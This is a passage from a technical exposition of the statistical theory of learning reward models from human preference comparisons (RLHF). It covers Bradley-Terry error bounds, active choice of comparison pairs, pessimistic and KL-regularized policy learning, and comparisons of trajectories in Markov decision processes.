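When the reward gap between two items is large, nearly all the information comes from upsets, in which the labeler picks the worse item. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of upsets, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 upsets. At a gap of 5, an upset happens about once in 150 labels.

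The printed lemma's formula for $\gamma$ has $LB$ where it should have $2LB$. Each feature vector has length at most $L$, but the difference between two vectors pointing in opposite directions can have length $2L$, and the published proof uses $2LB$. If $LB=2.5$, the printed formula gives $1/\gamma\approx14$ and the correct one gives 150, so the number of comparisons implied by the bound differs by a factor of about 110.

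Most pairs may be far from this worst case. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers is consistent with a typical gap of about 1.6, where the inverse slope is 7. But a question with one correct answer can produce a much larger gap, and $\gamma$ depends on the largest gap.

Some of the growth is unavoidable when the dataset is fixed. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the worst-case error of any estimator diverges if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Das and colleagues derived a bound on the loss of a learned policy that grows as $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$ instead of $1/\gamma$. They believe, but do not prove, that the square-root factor is unavoidable when the goal is to recover rewards and not just choice probabilities. The standard error in the one-pair calculation is $\sqrt{1/(\gamma n)}$, which is consistent with their belief.

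Fewer comparisons are needed if labelers can judge new pairs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies online RLHF, where a policy produces new responses during training and labelers compare them. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards 5 and 6 points above a weak reference response. Labelers prefer them to the reference 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating those two rates by two standard errors takes about 4,000 comparisons. If labelers compare the candidates with each other, about 15 comparisons are enough, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

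In each stage of their algorithm, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from the policy that the previous stage produced, so the opponent improves along with the policy. The algorithm also favors responses that might have a high chance of winning, whereas earlier methods favored responses that might have a high reward. When a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability against that opponent, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. They used this inequality to prove that the number of comparisons needed to learn a good policy grows only polynomially with $R_{\max}$. Xie and colleagues had asked in 2024 whether any algorithm could achieve this and conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

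*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also changes the measure of error, evaluating algorithms by preference regret, a loss measured in choice probabilities instead of rewards. These advances are for learning a policy from new labels, and they don't help a developer whose existing dataset consists mostly of lopsided pairs.

### Items without features

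If each of $d$ items has its own score, a feature difference has a 1 for one item, a $-1$ for the other and zeros elsewhere. $\Sigma$ is then the *Laplacian* of a graph with items as points and compared pairs as edges. Each diagonal entry is the fraction of comparisons that involve that item. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the fraction that compare the row's item with the column's item.

Shah and colleagues showed that the squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate in the Laplacian norm is of order $d/n$, and that no estimator can do better than this order in the worst case once $n$ is large enough. The upper and lower bounds match in $d$ and $n$ but not in the reward range. Ignoring numerical constants, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is about 8 when the largest reward gap is 1 and more than 200,000 when it is 5.

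The Laplacian norm only counts pairs that labelers compared, so it doesn't measure how well the individual scores are known. For the ordinary squared error, summed over all items, Shah and colleagues proved an upper bound of order $d/(\lambda_2n)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This eigenvalue is close to zero when the graph has a bottleneck. The best possible order is $d^2/n$, or $d/n$ per item.

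The table gives the order for several graphs and a numerical example with 100 items. The example uses the Gaussian approximation, with equal true scores and comparisons spread evenly over the edges.

| Pairs that labelers compare | Total squared error | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 per score |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | $d^2/n$ | 20,000 |
| One item with each of the others (star) | $d^2/n$ | 39,000 |
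| All pairs within each half, and one pair across (barbell) | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ | 274,000 |
| Neighbors in a ring (cycle) | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ | 333,000 |
| Neighbors in a line (path) | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ | 660,000 |

On a path, the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate. On a barbell, every comparison of one half with the other depends on a single pair. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, errors were lowest for the star and the complete graph and highest for the path and the barbell, matching the theory.

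Comparing all pairs of 100 items takes at least 4,950 labels. For smaller budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an *expander*, a graph in which each item is compared with only a few others but every large group is well connected to the rest. This design also achieves the order $d^2/n$. They found the same dependence on $d$ and $n$ for noisy numerical scores, so the choice between scores and comparisons depends on how noisy each is.

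### Choosing the next pair

With features, the equivalent of avoiding a bottleneck is to choose pairs whose feature differences $z$ lie in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues suggest picking the pair with the largest $\|z\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$, which measures how poorly past comparisons cover $z$.

Das and colleagues argue for choosing prompts as well as responses. In their example, the responses differ in the second feature for only one prompt. A random sample will probably miss that prompt, in which case the estimate ignores the feature and the fitted reward prefers the wrong response to the prompt. With a million prompts and 1,000 comparisons, this happens at least 99.8% of the time, and the loss on that prompt is about 14 points of reward. However, Das and colleagues measure loss on the worst prompt. The average loss over all prompts is about 0.000014,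 so the example is a reason to choose prompts actively only if rare prompts matter.

Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, finds the pair of responses with the most uncertain reward gap for each prompt, then sends labelers the most uncertain pair overall. It measures uncertainty with the Hessian at the current estimate, which gives lopsided pairs less weight than $\Sigma$ does. The loss on the worst prompt falls as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. They tested a simplified version on movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of labelers. A reward model trained on 250 actively chosen comparisons was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random ones. In a dialogue test, the final policy beat the one from random selection 60% of the time. They had filled the pool for that test mostly with close pairs, where they expected random selection to do badly.

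Many such methods follow classical experimental design. *D-optimal* design minimizes the volume of the region that plausibly contains $\theta^*$, and *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest uncertainty in any reward gap. Zhao and Jun object that both consider only the width of the interval of plausible gaps and ignore its location. If the interval for one pair runs from 1 to 5, the better response is already clear, whereas a pair with an interval from $-0.3$ to 0.5 is still undecided, even though that interval is much narrower.

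Zhao and Jun's first algorithm is designed to make the uncertainty in each reward gap small relative to the gap, so it collects more labels on near-ties. They proved that the number of labels it needs adapts to the difficulty of the dataset. For logistic choices, the leading term of this number is optimal up to a factor that depends on the largest gap. But the goal is to identify the better response in every pair, which can take many labels on pairs where a mistake would lose almost no reward. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should also rank the responses below the best one.

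*Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that, for neural networks, D-optimal design on the last layer's features performed well and was stable. It suggests this may be because rewards are nearly linear in those features, and notes that the method depends on a well-trained embedding model.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead choose pairs of robot trajectories by expected information gain. They draw several plausible reward models and look for pairs on which the models' predictions differ. If two models are equally plausible, a label gives no information about which is right when both predict a 50% chance that the first trajectory is preferred, but about 0.53 bits when one predicts 90% and the other 10%. To keep the computation manageable for large networks, they track uncertainty in only a small number of directions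 in parameter space. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four other approximate Bayesian methods and ran much faster.

Actively choosing which pairs to compare can save many labels, even without features. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and used a tournament that favors comparisons with uncertain outcomes. The tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the scores better than the tournament did. The simulated labelers could declare ties, so part of the difference may arise because the Bradley-Terry model fits the data poorly.

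The savings are less certain when a language model supplies the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's errors may cancel out over an ordinary sample of pairs, but active selection changes the sample and can stop them from cancelling. The paper therefore recommends accounting for the judge's errors when choosing pairs.

### Rankings of several items

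InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses at once. The standard model for such rankings is *Plackett-Luce*, in which a labeler picks each of $K$ items as the best with probability proportional to $e^R$, then picks the best of those left in the same way, and so on. The chance that one item ranks above another is then exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

The reward can be fitted by maximizing the Plackett-Luce probability of each complete ranking, or by splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did. Zhu and colleagues proved that both estimates converge to the true reward at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ now counts rankings. Their bound for complete rankings has an extra factor of $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose proof. In large samples, however, the estimate from complete rankings has the smaller variance, because splitting ignores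 the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

They also ran a simulation with three features, $K=4$ and $K=9$, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both errors shrank as $n$ grew. The complete-ranking estimate was more accurate, and the gap was wider at $K=9$.

The difference may be modest in practice. If all items have equal rewards and each item has its own score, the variance formulas of Zhu and colleagues can be worked out by hand, and splitting rankings into pairs raises the variance by about 6% for $K=4$ and 14% for $K=9$. Treating the pairs as independent is a bigger danger because it overstates the amount of data. In the same case, a ranking of nine items yields 36 pairs but contains only as much information as about 12 independent comparisons, so the standard errors would be too small by a factor of 1.8.

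## Choosing actions with an estimated reward

The estimation bound limits the average error over the pairs that labelers compared, but a policy can take any action. The *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest estimated reward in each context, which favors actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and an exact estimate, while 100 others have a true reward of 0 and independent normal estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of the 100 has a 2% chance of getting a higher estimate than the good action, so there is a 90% chance that at least one does, in which case the greedy policy loses 1 point of reward.

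This loss is the policy's *suboptimality*, the true value $J(\pi^*)$ of the best policy minus the true value $J(\hat\pi)$ of the learned one. Gao and colleagues observed the problem in language models in 2022. As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the true reward first rises and then falls. Zhu and colleagues cite that result as practical evidence for a failure they proved in a very small example.

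### A counterexample with four actions

The example has one context, four actions and three features. The true parameter is $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, and the length limit is $B=2$. Labelers compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the remaining one.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it | Estimate if the single label favors $a_2$ (large $n$) |
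|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ | 1.46 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n$ | 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best action, $a_4$, appears in no comparison. Its reward is still easy to estimate because it equals $\theta_2$, which is also the difference in reward between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The weight $\theta_1$ is the difference in reward between $a_2$ and $a_3$, and only one label provides information about it.

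That label favors $a_2$, the worse action, 27% of the time. When it does, the likelihood rises with $\theta_1$, so the estimate is as large as the length limit allows, about 1.36 instead of −1. The greedy policy then takes $a_1$ and loses one point. More labels on $a_1$ and $a_2$ don't help because they carry no information about $\theta_1$.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. Their proof also requires the estimate of $\theta_2$ to be below 0.5, which they show only for $n$ above 500, and this requirement halves their bound. It is nearly unnecessary, because whenever the estimate of $\theta_1$ is positive, $a_1$ ranks above $a_4$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$, whatever the estimate of $\theta_2$. The estimate of $\theta_1$ is positive except in rare samples where the length limit forces it below zero. Allowing for these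 samples, the expected suboptimality is above 0.26 at every $n$ and approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows.

The estimation bound still holds because the norm of $\Sigma$ weights the squared error in $\theta_1$ by only $1/n$, but the greedy policy depends on $\theta_1$ equally at every $n$.

### Scoring policies by their worst case

*Pessimism* scores a policy by its lowest plausible value given the data. Let $\bar\phi_\pi=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]$ be the average feature vector of the actions that $\pi$ takes. Pessimistic MLE, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, has three steps.

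1. Compute $\hat\theta$ and form a confidence set of all $\theta$ with $\|\theta\|\le B$ and $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f$. The radius $f$ is the right-hand side of the estimation bound, so the set contains $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. For each policy, find the lowest value over this set, relative to a fixed reference vector $v$. Without the length limit, this worst case has a formula:
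$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_\theta\,\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$
3. Choose the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

The first term of the formula is the estimated value, and the second is a penalty for relying on directions that labelers rarely compared. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

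To prove the bound, we measure all values relative to $v$, which doesn't change their differences. If $\theta^*$ is in the set, the true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least $\hat J(\hat\pi)$, which is at least $\hat J(\pi^*)$ because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The suboptimality is therefore at most the gap between the true value of $\pi^*$ and its worst-case value $\hat J(\pi^*)$. Both $\theta^*$ and the worst-case $\theta$ lie within $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so they differ by at most $2f$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

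The norm on the right is a *coverage coefficient*, also called a concentrability coefficient. It is small if the comparisons measure the directions that matter for the best policy. The data need not cover other policies, because the algorithm gives poorly covered policies low scores. The inequality also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the algorithm does nearly as well as the best of the policies they cover well.

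In the four-action example with $v=0$, the coefficient for $a_4$ is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, so the suboptimality is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The coefficient for $a_1$ grows as $\sqrt n$, which cancels the decrease in the radius, so the penalty for $a_1$ does not vanish as $n$ grows.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with $n$ from 10 to 500, repeating the simulation 100 times for each value. As $n$ grew, the estimation error in the norm of $\Sigma$ shrank and the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy fell toward zero, but the greedy policy remained bad.

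The theorem's radius is far too wide to explain results at these sample sizes. With $C=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the penalty on $a_4$ at $n=500$ is about 32, but the reward of $a_4$ is only 0.1 higher than that of $a_3$. The algorithm would choose $a_3$ until $n$ reached about 50 million. This choice loses only 0.1 in reward, much less than the greedy policy loses by its mistake, but a practical version needs a much narrower confidence set.

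### The reference vector

A comparison gives no information about features that both actions share, but without $v$ the penalty would include them. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one context and two actions, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every feature difference is $(0,1)$ up to sign, so the data contain no information about the first feature's effect on reward. With $v=0$, the first action's coverage coefficient grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, but setting $v=(1,0)$ leaves only the difference $(0,1)$ and keeps the coefficient at most 1.

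They write that subtracting a constant vector $v$ from the features does not change the resulting policy. This is true of the greedy policy, but the pessimistic penalty depends on $v$, so the choice of $v$ can decide whether the method works. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data. In their four-action example, this is the vector of $a_2$, which appears in every comparison. With this choice, the penalty for uncertainty about $\theta_1$ falls on $a_3$ and $a_4$ instead of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The algorithm then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least one point every time, even if the single label is correct. The greedy policy makes this mistake only 27% of the time.

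The theorem allows for this failure, because the coverage coefficient of $a_4$ now grows as $\sqrt n$. But the failure means that pessimism succeeds in the example only because $v=0$ happens to match $a_3$, a fairly good action. If the true $\theta_1$ were $+1$, $v=0$ would be the bad choice. The data contain only one label about which side is better, so $v$ in effect determines which side the algorithm stays on when it is unsure.

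A safer choice is $v=\bar\phi_{\pi_0}$, where $\pi_0$ is a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as the language model before reward training. Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_0$ in the guarantee makes the right-hand side zero, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy is no worse than $\pi_0$.

### The best possible rate

Zhu and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method can achieve. They consider all problems whose coverage coefficient with $v=0$ is at most some $\Lambda\ge2$. For $d>6$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, they construct features for which every method has a suboptimality of at least order

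$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

in some problem. Pessimistic MLE achieves the same order, apart from the factor $1/\gamma$, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a constant. Keeping the suboptimality the same when $\Lambda$ doubles therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

The construction has $d/3$ contexts with three actions each. In every context, $a_1$ is slightly better or slightly worse than $a_2$, and labelers compare each only with $a_3$. A fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve $a_1$, or about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ per context, so the standard error of the estimated reward of $a_1$ is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. If the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is about this size, no method can reliably tell which is better.

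### When greedy choice is good enough

The greedy policy's estimated value is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, which gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-\bar\phi_{\hat\pi})\le f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-\bar\phi_{\hat\pi}\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

This bound depends on the features of both the greedy policy and the best one. We don't know in advance which policy will be greedy, so the data must cover every policy that could be. If every eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at least $\kappa$, the norm is at most $2L/\sqrt\kappa$, and the gap between the greedy policy and the best one also shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

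In the counterexample, the smallest relevant eigenvalue is $1/n$, so this bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. The failure would disappear if a fixed share of the comparisons were on the neglected pair. With 1% of 10,000 comparisons on $a_2$ and $a_3$, the chance that at least half of those labels favor $a_2$ is about one in a million. When developers can still choose what labelers compare, it is better to collect data on the neglected directions than to correct for them afterwards.

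Pessimism is hard to apply to a neural network. With a linear reward, the worst case has a formula. The penalty still depends on features averaged over all contexts, so the algorithm can't choose the best action separately in each one. With a network, the confidence set contains every setting of the weights sufficiently close to the estimate. This set has no simple shape, so the algorithm would have to search for the worst setting for each policy it considers. The set's radius is also a problem, because the error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink with $n$.

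Zhu and colleagues point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning. They also suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from its starting model serves the same purpose by keeping the policy where there are data.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

That penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy maximizes

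$$J_\eta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,a\sim\pi}\left[R(x,a)-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The best policy for a reward $R$ is

$$\pi_R(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a')}}.$$

This policy is random, and a small error in the reward changes its probabilities only slightly, whereas such an error can make the greedy policy switch actions. The *plug-in policy* uses the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat R$ in the formula without adjusting for uncertainty. This is called greedy sampling in the literature on KL penalties, though the policy doesn't always take the action with the highest estimated reward.

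Write $\Delta=\hat R-R^*$ for the error and $\pi_t$ for the policy based on the reward $R^*+t\Delta$. Differentiating the penalized value along the path from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives

$$J_\eta(\pi_{R^*})-J_\eta(\pi_{\hat R})=\eta\int_0^1t\;\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\Delta(x,a)\big]\,dt.$$

The suboptimality scales with the squared error because the penalized value is flat near its maximum. With two equally good actions, an even reference policy and an error of $e$ in the reward gap, the suboptimality is about $\eta e^2/8$. An error shared by all actions in a context doesn't change the variance, which is convenient because comparisons can't determine a constant added to all rewards in a context.

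Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used an inequality of this kind to show that the penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed for a suboptimality of $\epsilon$ from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/\epsilon$. The inequality bounds the suboptimality by the squared error of the estimate, which falls as $1/n$. Earlier analyses missed this improvement because they used the size of the error instead of its square. Zhao and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least the smaller of $\eta/\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a factor for the complexity of the reward class.

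### What the data must cover

The variance in the integral is an average over the policies $\pi_t$, which the data may not cover. The 2024 method therefore collects labels in two stages. Labelers first compare responses from $\pi_0$, and a reward estimate from these labels gives an intermediate policy. They then compare responses from that policy, and a second reward estimate uses both sets of labels. After the first stage, the reward error is below $1/\eta$ everywhere, so the intermediate policy gives every relevant response nearly the required probability.

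The size of the first stage depends on a coefficient $D^2$. For a linear reward, $D^2$ is the largest value of $\|\phi(x,a)-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\phi(x,\cdot)\|^2$ over all actions, with the norm weighted by the inverse feature covariance under $\pi_0$. It measures how badly $\pi_0$ covers the worst-covered action and is of order $d$ if $\pi_0$ is well designed. Poor coverage adds to the number of comparisons here instead of multiplying it, so it matters little when $\epsilon$ is small.

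In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) kept the $1/\epsilon$ rate for a fixed dataset by returning to pessimism. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward, so that with high probability no estimate is too high. The resulting policy gives less probability to the actions whose rewards are most underestimated. The average squared error under any $\pi_t$ is then at most the average under the best penalized policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. They also proved that, for a fixed dataset, the rate must be multiplied by a coverage coefficient.

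Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reached the same rate with the plug-in policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^\eta$ times its probability under $\pi_0$. Data that cover $\pi_0$ therefore cover every candidate, so the plug-in policy needs no confidence set, although the guarantee is weaker by a factor of $e^{2\eta}$.

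The table omits constants and logarithms. Rewards are assumed to be between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the complexity of the reward class. $C_0$ is the largest ratio of a pair's probability under $\pi_0$ to its probability in the data. $D_*^2$ is the coverage ratio used to define $D^2$, averaged over the actions of the best penalized policy.

| Method | What the data must cover | Comparisons for a suboptimality of $\epsilon$ |
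|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, no KL penalty (Zhu and colleagues) | The best policy | $\Lambda^2d/\epsilon^2$ |
| KL penalty, two stages of labels (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | Every action | $d\,\max(\eta^2D^2,\ \eta/\epsilon)$ |
| KL penalty, pessimism, fixed data (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | The best penalized policy | $\eta D_*^2d/\epsilon$ |
| KL penalty, plug-in, fixed data (Wu and colleagues) | The reference policy | $\eta e^{2\eta}C_0d/\epsilon$ |
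| Chi-squared penalty, plug-in, data from $\pi_0$ (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | No further condition | $\eta d/\epsilon$ |

The last row replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large departures from $\pi_0$ more heavily. The learned policy then stays so close to $\pi_0$ that no coverage coefficient appears. The 2025 analysis by Zhao and colleagues is mainly about numerical scores, but they extend it to comparisons and get similar rates. In their simulations with scores, changing the reference policy changed the suboptimality under KL but had little effect under chi-squared once the sample was large.

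All these results assume that developers can compute the best penalized policy for a given reward. For a language model, the denominator of $\pi_R$ is a sum over every possible response, so training only approximates this policy.

### What the faster rate is worth

The $1/\epsilon$ rate applies to the penalized value, and the best penalized policy can have a lower true reward than the best policy overall. The shortfall is at most $\log(1/p)/\eta$, where $p$ is the probability that $\pi_0$ gives to the best response. If $p$ is 1%, this bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only when $\eta$ is above about 46. To approach the best unpenalized reward, $\eta$ has to grow as $1/\epsilon$, so $\eta/\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ again. The faster rate therefore helps only developers who want to stay near $\pi_0$ anyway, for instance because they don't fully trust the reward.

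A large $\eta$ also makes the guarantee for the plug-in policy useless. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, data from $\pi_0$ itself, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires about 12,000 comparisons at $\eta=1$ and 180 million at $\eta=5$. At $\eta=46$, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ alone is about $10^{40}$. They tested the method only at $\eta=1$, in an online simulation with six actions, where the plug-in policy did slightly worse than methods that explore deliberately.

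The penalty doesn't fix the four-action counterexample either. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta=1$, the plug-in policy's expected suboptimality in penalized value approaches about 0.18 as $n$ grows. The theorem doesn't apply because $\pi_0$ gives probability 1/4 to $a_4$, which appears in no comparison. A KL penalty discourages every departure from $\pi_0$ equally, whether or not labelers have compared the actions involved. It can replace pessimism if the compared responses came from $\pi_0$, but it is a poor substitute if they came from other models.

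For numerical scores, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determined where the faster rate ends. With $S$ contexts, $A$ separate actions and a probability ratio of at most $C_*$ between the best penalized policy and $\pi_0$, the best achievable suboptimality is of order

$$\min\left(\frac{\eta SAC_*}n,\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC_*}n}\right),$$

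up to logarithms. A pessimistic algorithm achieves it for every $\eta$. If $SAC_*=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the order is 0.01 at $\eta=1$ and rises to 0.1 at $\eta=10$, after which weakening the penalty further makes no difference.

Coverage is less of a problem when the policy collects its own data. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism, which favors actions whose rewards might be high, and needs no separate coverage assumption. The bound on the algorithm's total suboptimality over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, but it also grows with the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a new observation can add information that earlier ones did not provide.

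Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound for the plug-in policy, with either scores or Bradley-Terry comparisons. For scores, the bound contains $e^{2\eta}$ instead, so the plug-in policy has a better guarantee than optimism only when the penalty is strong. For a linear reward, the eluder dimension is roughly the number of features, $d$. The largest GPT-3 has 12,288 features, which makes the two guarantees equal at an $\eta$ of about 4.7, ignoring constants and logarithms.

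## Comparing trajectories and actions in Markov decision processes

These guarantees all concern one decision at a time. In an MDP, labelers can choose the better of two trajectories or the better of two actions in a given state. Logistic regression on trajectory comparisons estimates the reward, while logistic regression on action comparisons estimates each action's long-run value, so the two need different data.

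### The likelihood for two runs

Let $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ and $\tau'$ be two trajectories that start in the same state. With a linear reward, the total reward of $\tau$ is $\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)=\sum_h\phi(s_h,a_h)$ is the sum of the features along the run. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\sigma(\theta^\top z),\qquad z=\Phi(\tau)-\Phi(\tau').$$

The loss, gradient and Hessian are the same as in the bandit, with this new $z$.

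Suppose a robot crosses a yard, and the two features count the coins and puddles it meets. Run A meets three coins and one puddle, and run B meets one coin and no puddle. The feature difference is $(2,1)$, so a label gives information only about $2\theta_{\text{coin}}+\theta_{\text{puddle}}$. If labelers prefer run A 73% of the time, this sum is 1. That fits a reward of 1 per coin and $-1$ per puddle, and it equally fits a reward of 0 per coin and 1 per puddle. A robot trained on the second reward would look for puddles, and more labels on the same two runs would not rule that reward out.

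Comparing a different pair of runs can separate the two weights. Suppose run C meets two coins and one puddle, and run D meets one coin and no puddle, so the feature difference is $(1,1)$. If labelers split evenly, the estimated weights sum to zero. Combined with the first equation, this gives 1 for a coin and $-1$ for a puddle. With 1,000 labels on each pair, the standard errors are about 0.10 for the coin and 0.15 for the puddle. If two runs differed by a single coin, 1,000 labels would give the coin's weight with a standard error of 0.07.

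### What comparisons of runs leave undetermined

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total reward of any trajectory with $H$ steps by $cH$, so comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't determine $c$. If every trajectory has $H$ steps, this doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because every policy gains the same amount.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step can change which policy is best when a policy can end the run early. Suppose a robot can leave through a door after 5 steps, which earns 1 and ends the run, or wander for 20 steps and earn nothing. Leaving is better, but with $c=0.1$ added, leaving is worth 1.5 and wandering is worth 2, so the robot learns to stay. Both rewards fit labels on runs of equal length equally well. Comparing a 5-step run with a 20-step run would distinguish them, since the constant adds $5c$ to the first and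 $20c$ to the second.

Comparisons also can't identify a bonus that later steps cancel. *Potential-based shaping* assigns each state a number $f(s)$ and adds $f(s_{h+1})-f(s_h)$ to the reward at step $h$. Over a run, these terms sum to $f$ at the end minus $f$ at the start. If both runs start in the same state and $f$ is zero once a run is over, the labels and the ranking of policies stay the same. When labelers compare short clips that stop partway through a run, the value of $f$ at the end no longer cancels.

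### The error bound and the horizon

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues extended their estimation bound to trajectories. The formula is the same as for a contextual bandit, except that $\Sigma$ is now the average outer product of differences in summed features and

$$\gamma=\frac1{2+e^{2HLB}+e^{-2HLB}}.$$

The rewards of two actions differ by at most $2LB$ at each step, so the total rewards of two trajectories differ by at most $2HLB$ over a horizon of $H$ steps. $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at $2HLB$, so it depends on the horizon.

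The printed lemma omits the term $e^{2HLB}$, which grows with $H$. Without it, $\gamma$ would be between $1/3$ and $1/2$, although the slope of the logistic function never exceeds $1/4$, and longer trajectories would be slightly easier to learn from. The proof in the appendix has the full expression. The lemma also has $d\log(1/\delta)$ where the proof has $d+\log(1/\delta)$.

The missing term is large. If $2LB=1$ and $H=10$, the largest gap is 10 and $1/\gamma$ is about 22,000, compared with 5.1 for a single step. The bound contains $1/\gamma^2$, so it requires about 19 million times as many comparisons as a single step. The large-sample approximation contains $1/\gamma$ instead, which makes the factor about 4,300.

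Long runs are not always this bad, because the problem depends on the gap in total reward, not the number of steps. If the only reward comes at the end and is between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1 at any horizon. Gaps at different steps can also cancel. If the gap at each of 100 steps is an independent draw with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the total gap has a standard deviation of 3. The average label then has a weight of about 0.11 in the Hessian, a little under half the maximum of 0.25. The problem is worst when one run is better at nearly every step, as when labelers compare a trained robot with an untrained one.

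When $2LB=1$, cutting 100-step runs into 5-step clips lowers the largest possible gap from 100 to 5. This is a statistical argument for the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used, but labels on short clips depend on how people judge an unfinished run.

Demonstrations fit the same framework if we treat each one as the winner among all runs that the person could have chosen. Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for this method, *max-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. Under this bound, the number of demonstrations required grows with the square of the number of possible runs. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million runs, and the square of that is about a trillion. They expect that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons would improve the bound.

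### Learning a policy when the transitions are known

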